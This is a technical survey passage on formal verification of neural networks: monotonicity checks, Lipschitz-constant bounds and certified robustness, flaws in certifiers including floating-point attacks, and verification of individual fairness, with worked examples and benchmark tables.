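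Lipschitz residual designs start with a network g whose slope in each input is guaranteed to lie between −K and K, and then add Kxᵢ for each monotone input. The sum's slope in those inputs then lies between 0 and 2K, so the sum is monotone in them. For the example network |x|, K = 1 is enough, because |x| + x = 2 ReLU(x) is monotone. If K is too small, the model can't fit steep trends. Sartor and colleagues add that this approach depends on very specific activation functions.

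Liu and colleagues compared their certified networks with several of these designs. The table shows averages over three runs. The blog task is to predict comment counts, so a lower error is better.

| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Blog comments, error | Loan defaults, accuracy | Chest X-rays, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 0.168 | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 0.163 | 64.9% | 64.3% |
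| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Certified network | 68.8% | 0.158 | 65.2% | 66.3% |

The certified networks come first in every column, though on loans the lead is only 0.1 percentage points. Their lead on X-rays depends on training the image-processing part of the model together with the rest, which Liu and colleagues say isn't possible with lattices. When they left that part fixed, accuracy fell to 62.3%, below every other method in the table.

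These figures don't measure how monotonicity itself affects accuracy, because the comparison has no unconstrained network. Sivaraman and colleagues included one. On Boston house prices, with crime rate as the monotone feature, the mean squared error was 14.4 for the unconstrained network, 25.9 for a min-max network, 12.1 for a deep lattice network and 11.1 for their own retrained network with its envelope. On the car data, with weight as the monotone feature, the lattice network had the highest error, 16.8, compared with 9.3 for the unconstrained network and 8.9 for their own method. Errors varied widely between runs, often by 2 to 3 points, but the results suggest that when the real relationship is monotone, requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy little or not at all, and that the losses come from restrictive architectures.

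### Remaining life of aircraft bearings

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, has worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The network takes a time window of sensor measurements as input, and ground maintenance crews use its output. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their joint report of April 2023, which examined how formal methods could support the certification of such networks. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists monotonicity, stability and robustness among the properties they verified.

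The company also turned the estimator into a public benchmark with three convolutional networks of different sizes. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* shows that the benchmark was already part of that year's competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the monotonicity properties cover monotonic shifts of 5% to 20% from a randomly chosen test point. The robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of the inputs.

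All of these monotonicity properties are local, so a single run can refute them. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced global properties with a representative set of local ones at the test points, so that existing tools could handle them efficiently. They combined bound propagation with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how well the local properties approximate the global ones.

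The approximation can be poor. If the test points of the example network are 0.3 and 0.7, every upward shift of up to 0.2 raises the output, so all the local checks succeed even though the network violates monotonicity on the whole negative half of its domain. Local checks on the bearing estimator can likewise miss violations for patterns of wear that the test data don't contain. EASA concludes that the tools need further development before they can scale to such applications, and Cofer expects the first approvals for demanding uses to be for networks whose inputs are a few well-defined sensor readings.

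A second aviation study, *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau et al., 2024), covers the whole input space of a smaller problem, estimating an aircraft's braking distance with a neural network. Its method computes lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, and tightens them step by step. This is more informative than a yes or no for a network that is almost monotone, but the share depends on what counts as a failure. In the example network, the slope is negative on half of the domain, yet nearly every input belongs to some pair that violates monotonicity.

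For remaining-life estimates, a developer may be able to avoid the verification problem. MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* describes an estimator that combines partially and fully monotone networks so that the predicted remaining life always decreases over time. The fully monotone part uses a residual term like the one described above. This design guarantees that the estimate decreases but not that it is accurate, so a bearing could still fail long before the estimate reaches zero.

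## Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A network N is K-Lipschitz if

for all x, x′, ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

The smallest K for which this holds is the network's Lipschitz constant. For the example network it is 1, because the absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves do, and for 0.2 and 0.7 they differ by exactly as much.

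K depends on how we measure distance. For example, if a function adds up the 784 pixels of a digit image, raising every pixel by 0.01 raises the sum by 7.84. The L-infinity distance between the two images is 0.01, so K is 784 in that norm. The L2 distance, or straight-line distance, is 0.28, so K is 28. Most research on Lipschitz bounds uses L2, and its results don't transfer to L-infinity without a conversion.

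The choice of K also depends on the units of the inputs. In a house-price model, an extra square metre and an extra room count as changes of the same size under a single K, so the developer should rescale the inputs before choosing K.

### The encoding

The encoding by Boetius and Leue hardly needs an input generator, because the requirement compares all pairs of inputs. The box contains two complete inputs, and the generator returns them unchanged. The satisfaction function is

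S(x, x′, y, y′) = K‖x − x′‖∞ − ‖y − y′‖∞.

The permitted output change thus depends on the inputs. For the example network with K = 0.9, the pair (0.2, 0.7) is a counterexample because it gives 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. With K = 1, the same pair gives 0.

Athavale and colleagues require the output change divided by the input distance to be at most K, with a separate K for each output. Multiplying both sides by the input distance gives a form that ReLUs can compute.

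As with monotonicity, S is 0 whenever the two inputs are equal, which makes the proof awkward for many verifiers. Most methods for bounding K use weights or slopes instead of the encoding.

### From K to robustness

If two inputs are within distance δ of each other, the outputs of a K-Lipschitz network differ by at most Kδ. The network therefore satisfies the bounded-output-change definition of global robustness at every δ, with ε = Kδ.

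If each of a classifier's scores is K-Lipschitz, moving the input by a distance δ changes each score by at most ε = Kδ, so the winning score's lead over any other shrinks by at most 2ε = 2Kδ. If that lead is at least m at the original input, the class can't change at any distance below m/(2K).

If L2 distance is used for both inputs and scores, the safe distance is m/(√2·K). *Lipschitz Thinking* shows this with a formula that also covers other norms. When the input moves by δ, the list of scores moves by at most Kδ. The lead m shrinks most if the top score falls by Kδ/√2 and another score rises by the same amount, which reduces the lead by √2·Kδ.

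Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores often gives a larger safe distance than bounding each score separately. Suppose the example network's score for "far from zero" is |x| and its score for "near zero" is always 0.5. At x = 0.8 the lead is 0.3, and the formula m/(2K) gives a safe distance of 0.15. But the difference |x| − 0.5 is 1-Lipschitz, so the class is safe up to a distance of 0.3, which is the true distance to the boundary.

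Once K is known, checking an input takes one run of the network and a few comparisons.

### Why one distance is not enough

Bounded output change at a single δ doesn't imply a useful Lipschitz bound. Consider the ramp

R(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 0.1).

The ramp is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.1 between x = 0 and x = 0.0001, and stays there. No two outputs differ by more than 0.1, so the ramp satisfies the requirement with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, just as the example network does. But its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, and an attacker can cause the full permitted change by moving the input a thousandth of the permitted distance.

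For two inputs a distance d ≥ δ apart in a box-shaped domain, the requirement implies a bound proportional to d. We can divide the line between them into at most d/δ + 1 steps, each no longer than δ. Since d ≥ δ, this is no more than 2d/δ steps. Each step changes the output by at most ε, so the total change is at most (2ε/δ)d. The requirement gives no such proportional bound at distances shorter than δ.

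### The product of layer norms

The simplest upper bound on K multiplies the norms of the weight matrices:

K ≤ ‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W₁‖.

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the L-infinity norm, this factor is the largest row sum of absolute weights. In L2, it is the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, which requires iterative computation. ReLU never increases a distance, so it contributes a factor of 1.

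In the example network, the first matrix has the rows (1) and (−1), so its L-infinity norm is 1. The second has the single row (1, 1), so its norm is 2. The product of the norms is 2, twice the true constant. A slope of 2 would require both ReLUs to be active and to change the output in the same direction, but they are never active at the same time.

The error multiplies from layer to layer. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite earlier experiments in which the product was too large by factors ranging from about 100 to more than 10²⁰. They trace the looseness to several causes, including these:

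- **Dead neurons.** If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then z is always 0. The product of the norms is still a million.
- **Scaling between layers.** ReLU(100x)/100 equals ReLU(x), so we can rewrite the example network as ReLU(100x)/100 + ReLU(−x). The function is the same, but the product in the L-infinity norm rises from 2 to 101.

An optimiser can undo bad scaling by searching for the equivalent weights with the smallest product. On a three-layer network for handwritten digits with 100 neurons per layer, Kuang and colleagues reduced the L2 bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

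### Semidefinite programs

LipSDP, a method from 2019, gets tighter L2 bounds by using the fact that ReLU never decreases. Suppose an input changes by d, and the outputs of the example network's two ReLUs change by a and b. Each ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its own input and by no more, so a lies between 0 and d, and b lies between 0 and −d. This gives two inequalities, a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0. Multiplying out confirms the identity

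d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b).

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the network's output change, a + b, is at most d. This proves K = 1 without any splitting.

The two factors of 2 before the products are multipliers, one per neuron. For a larger network, a solver searches for the multipliers that give the smallest provable K. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a quadratic expression must never change sign. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general form. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per neuron because a version with a full matrix of multipliers has known counterexamples.

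LipSDP puts all the neurons into one large matrix constraint, which is slow to solve. Its successor ECLipsE breaks the constraint into a sequence of smaller ones, layer by layer, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts this approach to bounds on a limited region. On the digit network above, Kuang and colleagues report that ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling alone therefore achieved more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time.

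Certifying a class against an L2 change of 0.1 requires the winning score to lead by about 3.8 with the plain product, 3.1 after rescaling and 2.5 with ECLipsE.

These programs ignore a network's biases, the constants added in each layer. The functions ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) have the same weights, but the first is always 0, while the second has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1. A method that uses only the weights must return at least 1 for both, so it overestimates the first. Kuang and colleagues prove that this error can grow in proportion to the width of a layer.

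*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tightens bounds in a different way, using multipliers that capture ReLU more accurately. It also describes a test that can show that a bound is exact. The programs become intractable at hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first builds a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

### Slopes and exact search

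On a box, the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one output equals the largest norm of its gradient. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends this result to several outputs and arbitrary norms. For the L-infinity distance, the gradient's norm is the sum of the absolute values of its partial derivatives, because all inputs may change at once. Monotonicity depends instead on the signs of these derivatives.

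Bound propagation can therefore bound K by bounding the slope. It first runs forwards to find which neurons are certainly active or inactive on the box, and gives each remaining neuron a switch between 0 and 1. It then works backwards through the weights to compute an interval for the slope. In the example network, the slope is z₁ − z₂, where both switches lie in [0, 1], so the slope lies in [−1, 1] and K ≤ 1.

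This result is exact because the two switches enter the slope with opposite signs. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, but its slope is written as 2 − z₁ − z₂, which gives the interval [0, 2] and a bound that is again twice the true Lipschitz constant. In large domains most switches are undecided, and Kuang and colleagues consider the resulting bounds uninformative.

Exact methods determine whether each ReLU is on or off. Jordan and Dimakis encode the network and its gradient as a mixed-integer linear program, called LipMIP, which computes the Lipschitz constant for the L1 and L-infinity norms. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. They don't expect the method to scale to large image classifiers, but they use it to measure how far other methods' estimates are from the true constant.

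Their method has to handle the kinks carefully. At x = 0, PyTorch returns a slope of 2 for the complicated version of x above, although the true slope is 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for almost all choices of weights, such errors can't affect the result.

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) bounds the Lipschitz constant by branch and bound, splitting the domain until the bound is as precise as the user wants. It works for any p-norm. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses programs with quadratic constraints to compute lower and upper bounds on the constant, and gives conditions under which both are exact.

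| Method | Bound for the example network | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2 | One norm per layer | Ignores signs, biases and inactive neurons |
| Semidefinite program | 1 | Grows quickly with the number of neurons | Ignores biases |
| Intervals for the slope | 1 | A few passes through the network | Very loose on large domains |
| Mixed-integer program or branch and bound | 1 | Exponential in the worst case | Feasible only for small networks |

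The first two methods also ignore the domain. The function |x| + 100 ReLU(x − 5) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on [−1, 1] and 101 on the whole line, and neither method can return less than 101.

### How hard the problem is

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is at most a given number. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for all such networks.

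The Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate. For the L1 and L-infinity norms, Jordan and Dimakis show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly N, the size of the network's description. The exact factor is N^(1−c) for any constant c > 0. The proof relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time.

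*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant K within any factor is NP-hard in every p-norm. An algorithm with any such guarantee would have to return 0 for a constant network and a positive number for any other, so it would also decide whether a network is constant, which is already hard.

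The same paper studies whether few inputs make the problem easy. With one hidden layer and d inputs, the exponent of N in the running time must still grow in proportion to d, again under the exponential time hypothesis.

Restricting the architecture helps only in some norms. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with one hidden layer that can represent only convex functions. For these networks, the problem is tractable in the L1 and L-infinity norms, but the hardness result for few inputs still holds for L2 and every other rational p between 1 and infinity. In those norms, enumerating the network's linear pieces is close to the best possible method.

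These results concern the worst case over all networks, but a developer who chooses the weights can aim for a network whose Lipschitz constant is easy to bound.

### Training against the bound

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* does this with the product of layer norms. During training, the software computes K from the current weights and adds an extra score for the rejection class ⊥. In the L2 version that *Lipschitz Thinking* describes, the extra score is

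(second-highest score) + √2·K·δ.

The network rejects an input when this score is the highest, which happens exactly when the lead is too small to certify the answer at distance δ. Ordinary training then rewards correct answers that are also certified, which encourages a small K and large leads.

This kind of training can also make the product bound much tighter, as it does for interval bounds. Tobler and colleagues used it to train a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons. Their bounds certified 95.74% of the test images at an L2 distance of 0.3. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust, so at most 1.72% of the test images were robust but uncertified.

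Kuang and colleagues argue that the product is a better training target than semidefinite bounds. When they replaced ReLU with cosine and sine activations, their networks fitted the data better than four established designs for most of the Lipschitz limits they tested.

### Layers with a constant of 1

Another approach builds the network from layers that are each 1-Lipschitz, so that the whole network has K ≤ 1 by construction. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its L2 length. *Lipschitz Thinking* distinguishes three ways to keep the weights orthogonal or close to it:

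- A penalty in the training objective pushes them towards orthogonality, but they may not reach it, so the bound isn't strict.
- A formula turns any matrix of free parameters into a suitable one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
- The optimiser moves only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

ReLU fits badly into this scheme because it sets negative values to zero, and a plain stack of norm-limited matrices and ReLUs can't represent |x| with its full slope. The example network needs layer norms with a product of 2 to get a slope of 1. Some designs therefore sort pairs of values instead of removing the negative ones. Others add the layer's input back to its output. For example, x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, and layers of this form are provably 1-Lipschitz.

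According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, 1-Lipschitz networks with such added inputs can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded domain. It is unknown whether this also holds for several outputs. The attention layers in language models are harder to handle because their weights depend on the input, which leaves them with no Lipschitz constant on an unbounded domain. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions, but according to the tutorial, no model that uses them is known to have certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

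### Certified accuracy on images

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate at the chosen distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following results for a 1-Lipschitz design that replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image and uses the absolute value as its activation. Distances are measured in the L2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

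| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
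| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

No complete verifier can handle networks close to this size. However, the certified distances are small. An L2 distance of 36/255, about 0.14, lets an attacker change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each.

Lipschitz networks lose a lot of accuracy on difficult datasets. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 80% accuracy, while LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter network for a distance of 1, its accuracy fell to 41.0%. Its certified accuracy was 22.4%, compared with a previous best of 14.2% among Lipschitz networks. On CIFAR-10, an older design called AOL certifies 49.0% of images at a distance of 108/255, more than LipNeXt does without synthetic images, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

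More training data improves certified accuracy, with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

### Errors in the certifiers

A certificate is only as good as the program that computes it. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the published code for globally robust networks:

- A bug in the computation of K gave values that were far too small for some weights. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 distance of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.
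- The code certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every distance, although such an input lies right on a decision boundary.
- Rounding could turn K into 0 when the weights were tiny.

The method could also overstate the certified distance by underestimating K. Its code estimated each matrix norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and approaches the norm from below.

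Their own certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Each round replaces M by MᵀM, which squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the Frobenius norm is √5 ≈ 2.236. After one round the singular values are 4 and 1, and the square root of the new Frobenius norm is 2.031. After a second round, the fourth root is 2.001. All three values are upper bounds on the true norm of 2.

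Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, and proved that the certifier certifies only robust outputs. It does its own arithmetic with exact fractions and takes about 8 milliseconds per output. Computing the bounds beforehand took 20 minutes for a network that classifies images of clothing and hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The certifier covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The CIFAR-10 network reached a certified accuracy of just 35.95% at a distance of 0.141.

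The proof treats the network as a function on real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the slack in Lipschitz bounds doesn't always absorb the deployed network's rounding errors. For the three normally trained image networks, a search found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the usual distances, it found none for real test images.

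An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every neuron in a digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in the deployed network, rounding the large numbers loses small differences between scores. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same manipulation produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10.

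A larger K can't fix this, because a network that rounds isn't Lipschitz at all. Two inputs may be arbitrarily close and still round to outputs a fixed distance apart. Murray therefore increases the lead that a certificate requires by a separate allowance for rounding. On the digit network, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the rounding errors in advance raised it to 27.52%. Murray also computed the matrix norms for CIFAR-10 in under 20 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that implements it.

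### The steepest place in the domain

A common objection is that the steepest place in the domain determines K for every input. A classifier may be very steep on images of static and nearly flat around real digits, yet the certificate for each digit has to use the steep value.

*Lipschitz Thinking* describes a standard classifier whose lead, the difference between its top two scores, falls from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07 near one CIFAR-10 image. The lead therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least 146. With that constant, an image with a lead of 1 gets a certified distance below 0.007, however flat the network is around it.

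Training against the bound removes much of this problem, but not always. On the CIFAR-10 network of Tobler and colleagues, the global bound certified 46.1% of the test images, and Murray's attacks succeeded on at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, and Murray takes this as a sign that the bound is loose there.

A global Lipschitz bound can certify more correct answers than a local method. Murray compared the global bound with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method that analyses the region around each input separately. DeepPoly had the easier task because it only had to verify boxes inside the L2 balls that the Lipschitz certificates covered. In exact arithmetic, DeepPoly certified more correct answers than the global bound on CIFAR-10 (41.3% versus 36.0%), but far fewer on the clothing images (49.4% versus 79.5%). The networks had been trained for Lipschitz certificates, which favours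 the global bound.

A developer can also compute a separate Lipschitz bound K for each part of the domain. Branch and bound already produces these local bounds, and a certificate can use a part's bound if the certified region lies entirely within that part. This works only for networks small enough to search.

A single K works best for a network that is equally steep everywhere. The function |x| − 0.5 has a slope of 1 or −1 at every point except 0, so its certificates equal the true distance to the decision boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes classifiers designed to have this property near their boundaries.

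The objection applies to using K to certify individual inputs. But if the requirement itself is that a price or a control signal must never change faster than a fixed rate, the verifier has to find the steepest place in the domain.

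## Fairness between similar individuals

A Lipschitz bound can also express a fairness requirement. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a fair procedure treats similar individuals similarly. In their version, the procedure gives each person a probability, such as a 70% chance of getting a loan. The probabilities for two people must not differ by more than the distance between them, which measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) therefore treats this requirement as an instance of global robustness.

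Someone has to choose that distance, and people may disagree about the choice. Most fairness verifiers check a simpler requirement, under which two people are similar only if they match in everything except a sensitive attribute.

### Changing only the sensitive attribute

Dependency fairness requires that changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, never changes the class. If s is the sensitive attribute and z contains all the others, the requirement is:

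for all s, s′ and z, class(N(s, z)) = class(N(s′, z)).

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, call this property causal fairness, and many other papers call it individual fairness. It doesn't force the network to be constant, because z stays fixed, so a lender can still approve applicants with high incomes and reject those with low incomes.

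Boetius and Leue encode the requirement with one copy of the network for each value of the sensitive attribute. The input generator takes one person and returns one version of that person for each value. The satisfaction function is non-negative when the same class has the highest score in every copy.

Suppose a lender's network takes a group s, which is 1, 2 or 3, and an income z between 0 and 1. Its scores are

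- approval: z
- rejection: 0.5 + 0.1 × ReLU(s − 2)

The generator turns z into (1, z), (2, z) and (3, z). Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the approval score minus the rejection score in each copy. Either approval wins in all three or rejection does, so

S = max(min(m₁, m₂, m₃), min(−m₁, −m₂, −m₃)).

| Income z | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
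| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At an income of 0.55, the network approves applicants from groups 1 and 2 but rejects those from group 3. The same happens at every income between 0.5 and 0.6, because group 3 faces a higher threshold.

Although the encoding uses three copies, this is still a 2-safety property, because if the three decisions aren't all the same, two of them must differ. A network with no unfair pair is fair across any number of values, so *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses only two copies. An engineer can also compare group 1 with each of the other groups in a separate query. For a network with 50 ReLUs and an attribute with ten values, that means nine queries with 100 ReLUs each instead of one with 500, not counting the auxiliary networks.

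Other categorical attributes cause a practical problem because a box that contains the encodings of "teacher" and "nurse" also contains every value between them. A proof for the box still covers all real people in it, but a counterexample may lie between the two categories and correspond to no real person. Checking each combination of categories separately avoids this but requires many more queries.

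### Allowing small differences

The strict definition does not cover two applicants from different groups whose incomes differ by one euro. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) therefore also defines a looser version, in which each non-sensitive attribute i may differ by up to a limit δᵢ. For example, the two applicants' ages may differ by up to five years. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) likewise sets a separate limit for every attribute.

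This brings back the decision-boundary problem of global robustness. Suppose the sign of x in the example network represents a person's group and |x| a test score. The network is fair in the strict sense, because it gives r and −r the same output. But if scores may differ by 0.1, the inputs 0.45 and −0.55 are a counterexample, since the network classifies the first as "near zero" and the second as "far from zero".

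The same thing happens in any network whose class depends on a loosened attribute. As with global robustness, small steps connect any two incomes, and here each step also switches the group. The class must stay the same at every step, so income can't affect the decision. Giving an attribute a positive δᵢ is therefore equivalent to declaring it sensitive, unless its values have gaps wider than δᵢ. For example, a lender who treats applicants as similar when their ages differ by up to five years effectively prevents the network from using age.

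Biswas and Rajan ran two sets of loosened queries on 25 networks. One set tested whether a network was fair with respect to race when the two individuals being compared could also differ in marital status. They got an answer for 21 networks in the first set and 22 in the second, and found a fairness violation in every case. We should expect violations unless a network ignores the loosened attribute.

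### How the verifiers work

Urban and colleagues' tool, Libra, works backwards from each decision to the set of inputs that lead to it, rather than comparing copies of the network. It then drops the sensitive attribute from these sets. If two of the sets now overlap, the sensitive attribute decides the outcome for the people in the overlap.

Suppose a network rejects people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 euros and approves everyone else. If we ignore age, the rejected requests are those above 10,000 euros, while the approved requests include every amount. The two sets overlap above 10,000 euros, so the network is unfair with respect to age for those amounts and fair for smaller ones.

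An exact backward analysis may have to consider both phases of every ReLU. Libra therefore starts with a quick forward analysis, which divides the input space along the non-sensitive attributes until few enough ReLUs remain undecided in each part. It sets aside any part that would become too small. The remaining parts are independent, so Libra can analyze them in parallel on many processors.

Fairify passes two copies of the network to Z3, a general solver for logical formulas. It divides the input space into parts and, in each part, removes neurons that provably never activate before calling the solver. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that seem inactive based on 1,000 simulated inputs. A proof then applies only to the smaller network, so the developer would have to deploy that one.

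CertiFair builds the product network and passes it to PeregriNN, an existing verifier that replaces each ReLU with linear bounds and refines those bounds where necessary.

### What the verifiers found

Urban and colleagues first tested whether Libra could detect bias that they had put into the training data. They used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers labeled as good or bad credit risks. To make the data fair, they kept one age group and copied its members and their labels into every other age group. For the biased version, they gave bad ratings to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than 1,000 euros. The networks had 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons.

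Among requests above 1,000 euros, the median network trained on biased data treated people differently by age in about 23% of the input space, compared with about 7% for the median network trained on fair data. So a network can learn to discriminate even when no two people in its training data differ only in age and label. The data cover only a small part of the input space, and training doesn't control what the network does elsewhere.

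Libra could analyse larger networks when it had less of the input space to cover. On Adult, a US census dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, it analysed the whole input space for a network with 10 hidden neurons. With 40 hidden neurons, it covered at most 37% within the 13-hour limit. A network with 1,280 hidden neurons was too large to analyse on the whole space, but when the inputs were restricted to single white blue-collar workers in the private sector, aged 53 or under, Libra covered over 99.9% of them in 7 to 25 minutes.

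Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons, trained on German Credit, Adult and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. Without their methods, Z3 reached a verdict for only one network in 30 hours. Fairify reached verdicts for 19 networks in 30 minutes each, and for three of the remaining six when given an hour and smaller parts. All 22 verdicts were violations, so Fairify didn't prove any of the networks fair.

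A network with one counterexample may still be fair almost everywhere. For one German Credit network with 24 neurons, Fairify proved 199 of 201 parts of the input space fair and found violations in the other two. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than the overall verdict because it shows where to look for the fault. On most of the Adult networks, though, Fairify decided fewer than 1% of the parts in half an hour.

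Some counterexamples are also so implausible that the violations they show, though real, may never affect anyone. For example, Biswas and Rajan give a pair of 89-year-olds who each work 59 hours a week.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports that verification found 19 of 25 common classifiers unfair and left the other 6 undecided. Fairify's half-hour run gave the same numbers, so the two results may not be independent evidence. The paper's approach is to train networks for certified fairness from the start.

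In 2022, Khedr and Shoukry added a penalty to training that limits how far the outputs for two similar people can differ. They reported that it improved global fairness by 96% without a significant loss of accuracy. They measured fairness as the share of combinations of categorical attributes in which the verifier finds no counterexample, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one.

They also prove that the trained network is fair if the computed penalty reaches zero. However, the bound they use covers all pairs of people, not just similar ones, so a penalty of zero means that the network gives everyone the same output. For any useful network, the guarantee has to come from running the verifier afterwards.

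Newer tools do more than decide whether a network is fair. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes the percentage of individuals whom a network provably treats fairly. It combines interval bounds with repeated splitting, and the paper reports that this is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), builds a dual network for pairs of people and uses constraints from earlier runs to find inputs that take a different path through it. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims to correct unfair networks with a guarantee that doesn't depend on probability.

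### Proofs above a confidence threshold

Athavale and colleagues deal with the decision-boundary problem by adding a confidence threshold τ, as they do for global robustness. If the network's confidence in one person's class exceeds τ, a similar person with a different sensitive attribute must get the same class. They tested networks with up to 50 neurons:

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Threshold τ | Result | Time |
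|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10.2 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11.5 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7.4 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18.3 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 25.8 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 minutes |

The German Credit network has two classes, so its confidence is above 0.5 unless the classes tie exactly. These two proofs therefore cover practically every applicant. They are still a modest result, because a classifier that approved everyone would be perfectly fair and nearly as accurate as this network. About 70% of the people in the dataset are good risks, and the network is right 71% of the time.

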